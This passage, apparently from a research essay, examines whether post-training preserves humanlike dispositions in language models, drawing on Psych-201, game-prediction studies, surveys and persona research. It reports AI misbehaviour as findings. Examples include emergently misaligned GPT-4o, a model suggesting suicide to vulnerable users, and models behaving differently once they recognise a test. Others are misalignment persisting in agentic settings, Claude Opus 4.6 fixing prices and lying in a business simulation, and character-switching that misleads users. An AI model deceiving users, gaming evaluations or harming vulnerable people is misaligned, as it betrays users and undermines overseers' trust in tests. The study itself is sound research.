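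A little retraining can restore most of the assistant's original behavior. After 35 training steps on secure code, with little more than 100 examples, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. Health advice doesn't directly teach a model not to rob a bank or enslave humans, so the retraining probably brought back an existing character instead of teaching good conduct case by case. On a wider set of tests, though, some bad behaviors did not return fully to their original levels. Vetter and colleagues got a similar recovery without retraining by strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's role in the medically trained Llama, which reduced misaligned answers from 22.9 percent to 1.7 percent. These results concern the assistant's defaults and are little evidence of whether the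 base model's dispositions would return as easily.

### Drift as the purpose of post-training

Developers can reply that post-training is meant to change defaults. A base model may continue a question with more questions, and its answers to a moral question may resemble those of cruel writers as well as kind ones. Thede and colleagues make a similar point about later training. Shorter answers may annoy someone who wants a conversation but suit a lawyer who wants a standard reply, and a model that refuses incomplete requests may be less convenient but more cautious. By this argument, a difference from the base model can be called a defect only in relation to the model's intended use.

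The reply holds only for changes that developers chose. People use WildChat and Alpaca mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but that training also produced the stances on immigration. OpenAI's version of GPT-4o that answers every request also suggested suicide to vulnerable users without being asked, which Wang and colleagues think was probably an unintended result of training it to put helpfulness above everything else. In both cases, the developer could have met the stated goal without knowing what else had changed.

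Some unwanted drift may also be hard to avoid. When Thede and colleagues averaged a trained model's weights with those of its starting version, or trained fewer weights, the model kept more of its earlier behavior but learned less law. Replacing the legal data with general instructions did not consistently help.

A shop owner may want the customer-service model to recommend telling the manager about unsold food. If the model now also tells a student to report a friend's copied homework to the principal, the training has changed more than the store's policy required.

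## Predicting what people do: base models against post-trained models

A change in a model's advice does not show whether the model has become less like people. If 85 of every 100 shop workers would report the friend who takes unsold food, the customer-service model's training has made it more humanlike. To find out whether training has made a model more or less humanlike, researchers need a record of what people did in the same situation and a score for how well the model predicts their behavior.

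### Psych-201

Binz and colleagues assembled such a record, Psych-201, from hundreds of psychology experiments. It contains 25,906,599 responses by 208,021 participants, in tasks that include gambles, economic games, moral dilemmas, memory tests and judgments about language. Each participant's whole session is a text transcript. In one experiment, people decide whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words, and the transcript contains the instructions, followed by each string and the key the person pressed.

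The researchers feed a model the transcript and record the probability it assigns to each human response based on everything earlier in the transcript, including that person's previous responses. The score is the average negative log-likelihood of the responses, so lower is better.

Binz and colleagues scored base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B did best, with a loss of 1.557 nats per response, equivalent to choosing among 4.7 equally likely responses.

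The difference was greatest in tasks about reasoning and language. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn the shortcuts and biases that shape human decisions, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Suppose 40 percent of people solve a puzzle with two possible answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 does very well on a benchmark, but its loss on people's answers is 1.82 nats, compared with 0.67 for a model that matches people. In such a case, the same change that improves the benchmark score makes the model less like people.

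### The size of the effect

The difference is consistent but small. Binz and colleagues measure it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values, and average d across experiments. Instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models by 0.11, reasoning models by 0.14 and models with added vision by 0.07. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. If losses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen loss from the post-trained model is higher than one from the base model 53 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

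A small d can still reflect a real change, because d divides the change by the standard deviation across participants, which is large when some are much harder to predict than others. If the loss per response has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across participants, a d of 0.11 is a change of 0.033 nats, which makes each response about 3 percent less probable. The average participant in Psych-201 gave about 125 responses, and the probability of a sequence that long falls by a factor of about 60.

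The gap for instruction-tuned models also grew from one Qwen generation to the next, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. But d compares each post-trained model only with its own base, and the base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't mean that the newest assistants predict people worse than older ones did. It is also unclear from these figures which part of the newer post-training widened the gap.

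Adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, did not improve the predictions of either base or post-trained models. The effect size d was between −0.02 and 0.02 for both.

### Determinism and Centaur

Sharpening alone would raise a model's loss on human responses but leave its top choices unchanged. Binz and colleagues therefore counted how often a model's top choice matched the person's response in the experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models' choices matched less often than the base models', so sharpening can't be the only cause of their higher loss. The result doesn't show how much of the extra loss comes from sharpening and how much from changed preferences.

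Further training can also make a model predict people better. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. On Psych-201 tasks that Centaur had not trained on, it predicted people better than its base model did, with d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10, 95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.08 to 0.48). This suggests that what the training rewards matters more than whether a model is trained further.

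How far Centaur's advantage extends is less clear. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller base models on Psych-101. With new participants in familiar experiments, all 14 beat the best untrained model in the study, a Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. In 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three did. (That is a demanding standard for the smaller models, which may still have improved on their own starting points.)

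Critics had also found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when its prompt contained only the participant's earlier choices, so it might have learned little more than that people repeat themselves. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing the details of what participants saw and the results they got with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so they had been using those details. A later model, Chiron, combines individual predictions with training on how whole groups respond. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chiron reduced the error in estimating the size of experimental effects by 82 to 94 percent.

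### Repeated games, single games and lotteries

Post-training does not make models worse at predicting people in every setting. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on predicting 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks with each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale. In the negotiation game, a buyer and seller haggle over a price. The matrix games, each played for ten rounds, were the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players cooperate or defect, and a coordination game.

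For each decision, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to sum to one. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these probabilities and what people did. They dropped a pair of models from a game if either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on the possible answers, or if both had a correlation below 0.3. They counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor.

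| Setting | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across the first four rows, base models won 213 to 22. The last two rows come from separate datasets, one with 2,416 matrix games that people played once and the other with 1,001 choices between two gambles.

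The pairs were all tested on the same decisions and came from only 23 model families, so the 235 comparisons provide much less evidence than 235 independent ones would. Counting wins also leaves out how large they were. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's median advantage in correlation was very large in negotiation (0.43) and bargaining (0.36), but only 0.11 in repeated matrix games.

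### How people should act and how they do

Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal by distinguishing normative accounts, which describe how people should act, from descriptive ones, which describe how they do act. A bargainer who can have 10 dollars or nothing should take the 10 dollars, but many people reject an offer they find insulting. After several rounds, people also reward generosity, take revenge and stop trusting a seller who has lied. Preference training favors replies that human judges approve of, and these seldom include revenge. In a single game with no earlier rounds, people have less reason to depart from the textbook answer, so a model that favors that answer predicts them better.

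Some evidence for this comes from comparisons with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28.

The pattern also appears within the games that had several rounds. In the first round, the post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, although the last two margins could easily be due to chance. From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. This comparison uses the same games and players, so differences between datasets can't explain the change.

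However, "normative" here can mean either what game theory prescribes or what human judges approve of, and the two can conflict. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, while a judge who values fairness would presumably prefer cooperation. If post-trained models move toward equilibria, they may have learned this from worked problems in game theory rather than from judges' approval.

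The researchers also checked whether the prompt format explained the base models' advantage. In the main comparison, base models saw plain text, post-trained models saw the same text in their usual chat format, and base models won 9.7 times as often as post-trained models. That ratio fell to 5 when both saw plain text and to 5.3 when both saw the chat format, so the format may have enlarged the advantage but did not create it. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to act selfishly or emotionally, made almost no difference. Across ten such wordings in bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Base models needed a prompt that ended in a partly completed data field. Without it, the probability they gave to the possible answers fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent.

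Shapira and colleagues argue that catastrophic forgetting can't be the main cause, since a model that had only got worse would not beat its base model on lotteries and one-shot games. They conclude that the relevant knowledge survives and that post-training changes which behavior the model expresses. The first step counts only against general damage, because a model could lose knowledge about grudges while getting better at reading the rules of a lottery. The failure of the "predict a human" wordings also makes it less likely that the old predictions are still available and just no longer the default, though some other prompt or a brief retraining might restore them.

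All the participants in these games played against a language model, though nobody told them for certain that they were doing so. Their opponents may have been more polite or consistent than people, so the results may not fully apply to games between people.

### Overconfidence and the choice of metric

Psych-201 also includes gambles and one-shot decisions, and Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models did worse in every domain. Shapira and colleagues found that they did better at predicting choices in lotteries. Part of this disagreement may come from the metrics. Negative log-likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Correlation measures only whether the model's probabilities are higher where people choose an option more often, and shifting or scaling all the predictions equally doesn't change it.

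An invented example with four pairs of gambles shows how far the two metrics can diverge. The figures are the share of people who choose the first gamble and the probability each model assigns to that choice.

| Problem | People | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 2% |

The post-trained model's predictions have a correlation of 0.97 with people's choices, compared with 0.71 for the base model. But its loss is 0.79 nats, which is worse than the base model's 0.64 and the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50/50. At a temperature of about 2.9, its loss would fall to 0.59, nearly the lowest possible. Its predictions are therefore more informative about these choices than the base model's, but far too confident.

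Real post-trained models have this fault to a similar degree. *Safety-Flag* (2026) used general-purpose models to judge whether content should be removed, and found that the best temperatures for correcting their confidence ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decisions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning improved accuracy by 3.7 percent but increased calibration error by 13.1 percent, and that the chat format increased it by a further 2.7 percent. This would help explain why Binz and colleagues got worse predictions from instruction-tuned models with a chat format than without one.

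Correcting the models' confidence can eliminate the base model's lead. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared models' probabilities with the answers students gave to about 1,050 multiple-choice exam questions. For each model, Säuberli and colleagues chose the temperature that brought its probabilities closest to the students' answers, measured by KL divergence. After this correction, the instruction-tuned models did only slightly better than the base models. Neither kind did well, and very few of the tuned models beat a simple rule that gives the right answer the same fixed probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. The temperatures were also fitted to the same questions used for testing, so these results are a best case.

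Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because post-trained models also had lower accuracy on Psych-201, and accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, just as correlation largely doesn't. The two studies also showed the models different things. A Psych-201 transcript includes the participant's earlier choices, so even a series of simple gambles has a history, and base models had the advantage in games with a history. In the other study, each lottery stood alone, and the models had to predict the share of about 30 people who chose each gamble. Shapira and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities of the possible answers, whereas in Psych-201 a model loses points for any probability it gives to other text.

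The choice of metric also cannot explain why base models predict people better than post-trained models in repeated games but worse in one-shot games, since Shapira and colleagues used correlation for both. Calculating both metrics for single gambles, with and without the person's earlier choices, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the metric and how much from the earlier choices.

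### Which text the loss covers

The Psych-201 score is a loss, calculated with the same formula as pretraining loss, rather than a behavioral measure that detects what loss misses. Both average −log p over text that records what people did. Pretraining loss covers every token of novels, news and forum posts, while the Psych-201 score covers only the points where a person made a decision.

The customer-service model's loss on ordinary prose rose by 0.18 nats. Suppose the company asks real shop workers about the unsold food, and their answers match the split in the base model's replies: 60 percent would talk to the friend, 25 percent would stay silent and 15 percent would tell the manager. If the trained model gives these options probabilities of 15, 1 and 84 percent, the loss on the workers' answers rises from 0.94 to 2.32 nats, an increase of 1.38. The formula and the model are the same in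 both measurements, but this increase is more than seven times as large because every scored token is now a decision.

Choosing the text this way removes most of the dilution that hides dispositions in ordinary loss, but an average over Psych-201 can still hide a change in a particular disposition. Many of its experiments test how people learn which of several options gives the highest reward, so a model could become much worse at predicting generosity without its average loss changing much. For a claim about reciprocity, loss on the economic games is more relevant than loss on all the experiments, and loss on deciding whether a word is real or made up is hardly relevant.

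### Reading times

Psycholinguists have for years compared language models with people using the time readers spend on each word. A word's surprisal is a model's loss on that word, and people slow down at surprising words. Researchers predict reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and frequency, then measure how much adding a model's surprisal improves the prediction.

A lower pretraining loss does not make a model better at predicting reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that, across 13 models, those with lower perplexity fitted reading times worse. For instance, larger models predicted names too easily, probably because they had memorized more text. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fitted best after about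 two billion training tokens, a tiny fraction of modern pretraining. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) notes that a model trained on billions of examples can predict words that an average reader can't.

The evidence on whether post-training makes models worse at predicting human reading times is more mixed than summaries usually suggest. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) compared base and instruction-tuned models on two collections of reading times. On one, chat training doubled the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 76 to 153 and reduced its fit to the reading times from 10.33 to 8.97. On the other, perplexity rose from 45 to 64, but the fit improved from 6.41 to 7.07. Across all the paper's models and measures, the tuned model fitted worse in 19 cases and better in 15.

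Kuribayashi and colleagues base their stronger conclusion on a comparison at equal perplexity. Among base models, higher perplexity goes with a better fit, so the tuned models should have gained from their higher perplexity. In 32 of 34 cases, they fitted worse than expected for a base model with the same perplexity. That comparison may be unfair, because a small base model's high perplexity comes from a lack of knowledge, while a chat model's may come from overconfidence. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) used a correlation instead and found that instruction tuning generally didn't improve the fit, which is a weaker result than finding that tuning harms it.

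Loss and human likeness can even rise together. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on reading times for sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which mislead readers about their structure. Before fine-tuning, the models greatly underestimated how much these sentences slow people down. Afterward, the smallest model accounted for 73 to 83 percent of the slowdown in new sentences, and it also fitted reading times for ordinary stories better. Yet its perplexity on one set of stories rose from 53 to 80, which by itself would suggest that the model had forgotten a good deal of English.

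A model's output may also understate what the model represents. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which predictions taken from a model's inner layers fitted some human measures better than its final output did. But reading times reflect which words people find hard, so they are much better evidence of how people process language than of how they treat one another.

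### Opinion surveys

Surveys come closer to dispositions, and they allow a comparison with the whole spread of human answers. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral choices and other judgments. Their score depends on the total variation distance (TVD) between the human distribution P and the model's prediction Q, compared with a uniform guess U:

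S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and spreading probability equally over the options scores 0. If people split 70/30 and a model predicts 97/3, its distance is 0.27 and the uniform guess's is 0.20, so the model scores −35. (In practice, the researchers divide by an average over each dataset, so that a single even split does not distort the result.)

Across 13 pairs of models, post-training improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered it where they disagreed most. The change in score had a correlation of −0.942 with the entropy of people's answers, on a scale where 1 is an even split. Gains gave way to losses at an entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76/24 split on a question with two options. If people divided 60, 25 and 15 over the unsold food, the entropy would be 0.85, just inside the range where post-training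 lowers the score.

Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning added 6.46 points directly, probably through better instruction following, and subtracted 1.74 by narrowing the models' answers, so it helped on balance. Large models gained most. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 13.3 to 27.6, but some small models got worse. Centaur and the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama both improved on their shared base model. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 16.56, mostly by doing well where people agree. Centaur scored 8.54 and kept the base model's ability to predict disagreement.

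Hu and colleagues took the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models predict better that way. The comparison is therefore between what a base model would answer and what a tuned model can report about people's answers. Similarly, when Jang and colleagues asked models to choose options at random, the models could describe a distribution but failed to produce it.

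The base model can do much better than the post-trained model when both are measured by token probabilities alone. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), the base version of Llama 3 had a similarity of 0.765 to people's answers and the instruction-tuned version had 0.613, where 1 means identical. After fine-tuning on survey data, the instruction-tuned version overtook the base version on countries and questions that neither had trained on. The fine-tuning could have removed the disadvantage by teaching the model about surveys in general, without recovering anything from pretraining.

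Studies that score only the most common answer can miss these differences. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes a method that reduced errors in predicting the most common answer from 72.7 to 55.6 percent but matched the full distribution of answers less closely. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *BehaviorBench* that general-purpose models underestimated how varied people's responses are, while models trained on behavioral data often did worse at predicting individuals. A company might therefore use one model to predict what most customers would do about the unsold food and another to estimate how many would stay silent.

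## What would show that humanlike dispositions survived

To show that a humanlike disposition survived training, researchers need to know what the model does by default in many situations and what people do in the same ones. Each available measure provides this only under an assumption. Using loss assumes that a model that predicts people well also behaves like them. Using benchmarks assumes that knowledge and behavior change together, and the models whose stances changed while their exam scores held steady are evidence against that. Using behavioral probes assumes that a model's replies in a test match its behavior elsewhere, and using internal measures assumes that the patterns they detect control what the model does.

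### What loss covers and what it leaves open

Loss has advantages over any test of behavior. Scoring a few million tokens takes little compute, and a sample that size contains quarrels, apologies, favors and betrayals, including many that no researcher would have thought to test. Loss is also hard to game, because a model can improve its score only by giving more probability to what people wrote, not by professing admirable values. If loss stays low when measured separately on each kind of text, the model can still represent how people write and choose.

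But it may represent many different people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict behavior. In simplified form, the probability of an action a in a context c is

P(a | c) = Σ P(h | c) × P(a | h, c),

where the sum runs over kinds of people h. Suppose that 40 percent of the writers in a corpus retaliate against an insult 90 percent of the time, and the other 60 percent do so 10 percent of the time. After a neutral opening, a good model gives retaliation a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. After several pages by a vindictive writer, the probability should be close to 0.9.

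Low loss shows that the model can tell these writers apart and predict what each would do. It doesn't determine P(h | c) when the context is the assistant's turn in a chat, because the old text contains no such turns. One model could therefore retaliate in 10 percent of its replies and another with the same loss in 90 percent.

### Predicting a retaliator and being one

In an example from Marks and colleagues, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. This is no reason to think that an assistant built on the model would betray a colleague.

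An online commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues describes the difference as prediction versus steering. A prediction of what someone would do becomes steering when software carries it out. If the same model wrote David's reference in the assistant's turn, with access to an email account, Linda's prospective employer would receive it. Conduct therefore depends on which of the model's many possible predictions the system acts on. Li and colleagues suggest that future systems might combine one model that predicts with another that acts. The predicting model could have very low loss even if the acting model had no humanlike disposition.

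Post-trained models seem to represent the Assistant differently from other characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that a core of internal features is active when a model speaks as the Assistant or in an assigned role, but absent for characters in written stories. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also finds that the Assistant has a distinct place in a model's internal representations.

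However, learning to predict a character can also change how a model itself behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters. The characters' traits, including arbitrary habits such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger, could transfer to the Assistant.

A post-trained model's own preferences may also influence its predictions about people. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign a task the model prefers if it lands heads, or a harmful task it usually avoids if it lands tails. The model had to continue the user's text, not answer it. An ordinary coin would justify 50 percent for each side, but the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, which also swapped the sides, the post-trained model favored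 the preferred outcome, while the base model usually stayed near 50 percent. Such an influence could help explain why telling post-trained models to predict a human made so little difference in the bargaining games.

### The persona account and its critics

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behavior the Assistant character explains. On one view, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the model has alien goals and only plays the character. They also describe a mechanism in between. If training rewards a model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could switch, for that topic, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system misleads the user even though no character lies.

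If a disposition is a stable tendency of the whole system, researchers can measure it without first deciding whether the character explains all of the model's behavior or something else chooses between characters. But the answer affects how far their results generalize. If the character explains everything, its behavior in tested situations is a good guide to its behavior in similar untested ones. If something else chooses between characters, testing any one character's honesty could miss deception elsewhere in the system.

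Some commenters on the essay question whether the persona account predicts anything. One argues that the account would have explained the opposite of emergent misalignment equally well, since so many programmers are merely careless. One reply is that the training examples look far more deliberate than ordinary mistakes, and that in one experiment, training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it were in the 19th century. The critic concedes that the opposite of the bird-name result would be harder to explain, but still asks for surprising predictions made in advance. That request is fair because the account has so far mostly explained results that were already known.

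Another commenter expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant until the distinction between the character and the model breaks down. The result might not resemble anyone in the pretraining text, so a test that measures only human personality traits could miss it. A third commenter objects to calling assistants "astonishingly human-like", since any system that people find useful for working with human language will behave like them in some ways. A fair test of retention therefore has to measure behavior that a system doesn't need in order to be useful, so retaliation that also harms the retaliator is a better candidate than politeness.

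### Wording and stability

A questionnaire for people measures a respondent who exists before the test. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) points out that with a language model, the prompt is the measuring instrument and also helps create the respondent. Changing the wording may therefore change the character being measured as well as the measurement.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews studies of how large this effect can be. In one, trivial changes such as relabeling the options led models to change their answers more than 70 percent of the time. In another, such changes shifted the rate of a single moral category by as much as 164 percent of its baseline. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian attitudes, reversed the order of the answer options and found average changes of only 0.03 on its rating scale, which could be due to chance. However, shifts in opposite directions may have canceled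 out across the many models tested. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reworded a prompt and found small changes for GPT-5.4 and larger ones for other models. Sensitivity therefore has to be measured for each model and each test, and a change after training counts only if it is larger than the change that rewording produces.

Instructions should also change a model's disposition about as much as they change a person's. Murthy and colleagues estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much speakers in a politeness experiment wanted to appear to value honesty over kindness. The estimate was 0.49 for people told to be informative and 0.37 for people told to be kind. The same instructions changed the estimates for language models much more. A model could therefore match the human average by default and still change far more than a person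 does when given instructions.

### Statements, advice and acts

Asking a model about its values measures something different. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. The company could ask the customer-service model whether it believes in reporting friends, ask it what the shop worker should do about the unsold food, or give it access to the store's messaging system and see whether it contacts the manager. The model's stated belief, advice and action may differ.

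In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared the values models state with the advice they give. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas with two possible actions, asked ten people to choose between the actions in each, and collected 20 free-form recommendations per dilemma from each of 25 models. The models' stated values predicted their recommendations poorly. For example, many models endorsed thinking before acting but often recommended the impulsive option.

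The models' recommendations also varied much less than the human choices. When people were evenly divided, a model gave the same advice in more than 91 percent of its replies on average. A model choosing at random would score about 59 percent, because 20 random choices rarely split exactly 10 to 10. Single replies from ten different models agreed at least 83 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent by chance, so switching to another assistant would restore little of the human variety. Taubenfeld and colleagues instructed the models to commit to one action, which rules out hedging but doesn't by itself make them choose the same action every time.

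In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's statements about its own behavior contain any information specific to that model. They measured how often 12 models behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as how often a model gave up correct answers in each exam subject when a user objected. They then correlated these rates with several kinds of prediction.

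| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, shown the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

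A model's account of itself was thus no better than its account of AI agents in general. Models also predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. A post-trained model's claim to value loyalty, or to hold no grudges, is therefore weak evidence of whether a humanlike disposition survived.

Behavior in one test may not predict behavior in similar situations. Blandfort and Pawar also had the models act in newly written scenarios of the same general kind as the original tests. The average correlation between behavior in the two sets was only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 in a test of harmful conduct by AI agents. These correlations measure whether a model's riskier conditions in one set are also its riskier conditions in the other. A model could have a low correlation and still retaliate more than another model in both sets, so the result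 doesn't rule out general dispositions. But researchers should check each probe on a second, independently written set of situations before calling what it measures a disposition.

### Tests that the model recognizes

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in an experimental training run.

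A disposition could appear to fade when it hasn't if the model becomes better at recognizing tests. Suppose that a model retaliates in 30 percent of the situations it takes to be real and in 5 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 2 percent of the tests, the measured rate is 0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 5 = 29.5 percent. If it recognizes 20.6 percent, the measured rate is 24.9 percent. That is a drop of almost five points, even though the model's conduct outside tests has not changed. Because test awareness can rise with training, it can distort the before-and-after comparison that a study of retention needs.

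Researchers can score the tests a model recognizes as tests separately from those it doesn't, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. According to Marks and colleagues, Anthropic builds classifiers to detect evaluation awareness in a model's activations, and these could catch some of those cases.

The setting matters even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic in which standard alignment training made a misaligned model behave safely on chat-like prompts, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. A chat about the unsold food might therefore reveal little about how a model would behave when managing the store's messages and schedules.

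### Directions inside the model

Internal measures could in principle avoid the problem of staged behavior. Researchers find a persona direction by taking the difference between a model's activations when it displays a trait or plays a character and its activations when it does not. They can then measure how far its activations extend along that direction during any later reply. Marks and colleagues cite work that found such directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Moving the activations along one of these directions produced the corresponding behavior, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

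*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. Over a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted along this direction, away from the Assistant. A test with one question per conversation would measure only the model's starting position.

Marks and colleagues report that the axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble assistants. Post-training may keep the whole axis and move the model's default position to one end, so the survival of a direction doesn't show that a disposition survived. For example, a model that still represents anger need not act angrily. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that probes detected emotion equally well in base and instruction-tuned models, even though training had rearranged the representations.

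A model's representations of different people can also deteriorate. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme ratings when they answered questionnaires in character, and their ratings varied more across repetitions. In a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the internal differences between personas also spanned fewer dimensions. Asking a model to answer in the character of many different people could therefore separately test whether it can still simulate them.

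Marks and colleagues note that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make post-training seem to change less than it does. They cite a study in which less than 1 percent of features were specific to the post-trained model. But these features often concerned refusals and questions about the model's emotions, so even a small share may matter a great deal for the model's behavior.

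### Humanlike is not the same as good

Even if all these difficulties were solved and a model were shown to have kept its human dispositions, this would not show that the model was safe, because people also lie, bear grudges and take advantage of one another. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximize profit, it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations, both of which human managers have done. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior in AI systems to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. They find this somewhat encouraging because researchers know what such traits look like.

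Similarity to humans isn't always desirable, even when the behavior is harmless. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't recommend that an assistant choose its advice at random, in the same proportions as people would give it. If 15 percent of people would give bad advice, an assistant that imitated them perfectly would give bad advice to 15 percent of users.

A humanlike character today does not guarantee one later, either. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that an AI system would become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, in a different way than humans would, and so would arrive at different values. A commenter on the essay disagrees that a sudden change of character is likely, and argues that a system that turned on people after gaining power would have had a character that only signaled virtue from the start. On either view, good conduct in ordinary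 tests would not show how the system would act with much more power. A study should therefore report separately how closely a model's choices match people's and how good those choices are.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A better test would follow one model through increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. Researchers would save copies of the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model at perhaps six points during reinforcement learning. These points would be closer together at the start, because the largest shifts in Murthy and colleagues' experiment came in the first quarter of training. One reinforcement learning run would use mathematics, and another would use tasks that involve dealing with other people or agents. Comparing the two would show whether dispositions change with any long training or only when the reward concerns them.

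Every copy would take the same four kinds of test:

- loss on held-out human text, reported separately for stories, arguments, advice and other kinds of text,
- standard benchmarks,
- prediction of what real participants chose, with experiments such as those in Psych-201,
- the model's own choices in the same situations, with consequences inside the test.

The last two should use matched versions of each situation. In one version, the model predicts whether a person will withhold help from a partner who withheld it earlier, and in the other, the model decides whether to help in that person's place. If the prediction stays accurate while the choice changes, the model can still simulate a retaliator but is no longer disposed to act as one. People would have to play the same game so that researchers could compare the model's choices with the distribution of human choices.

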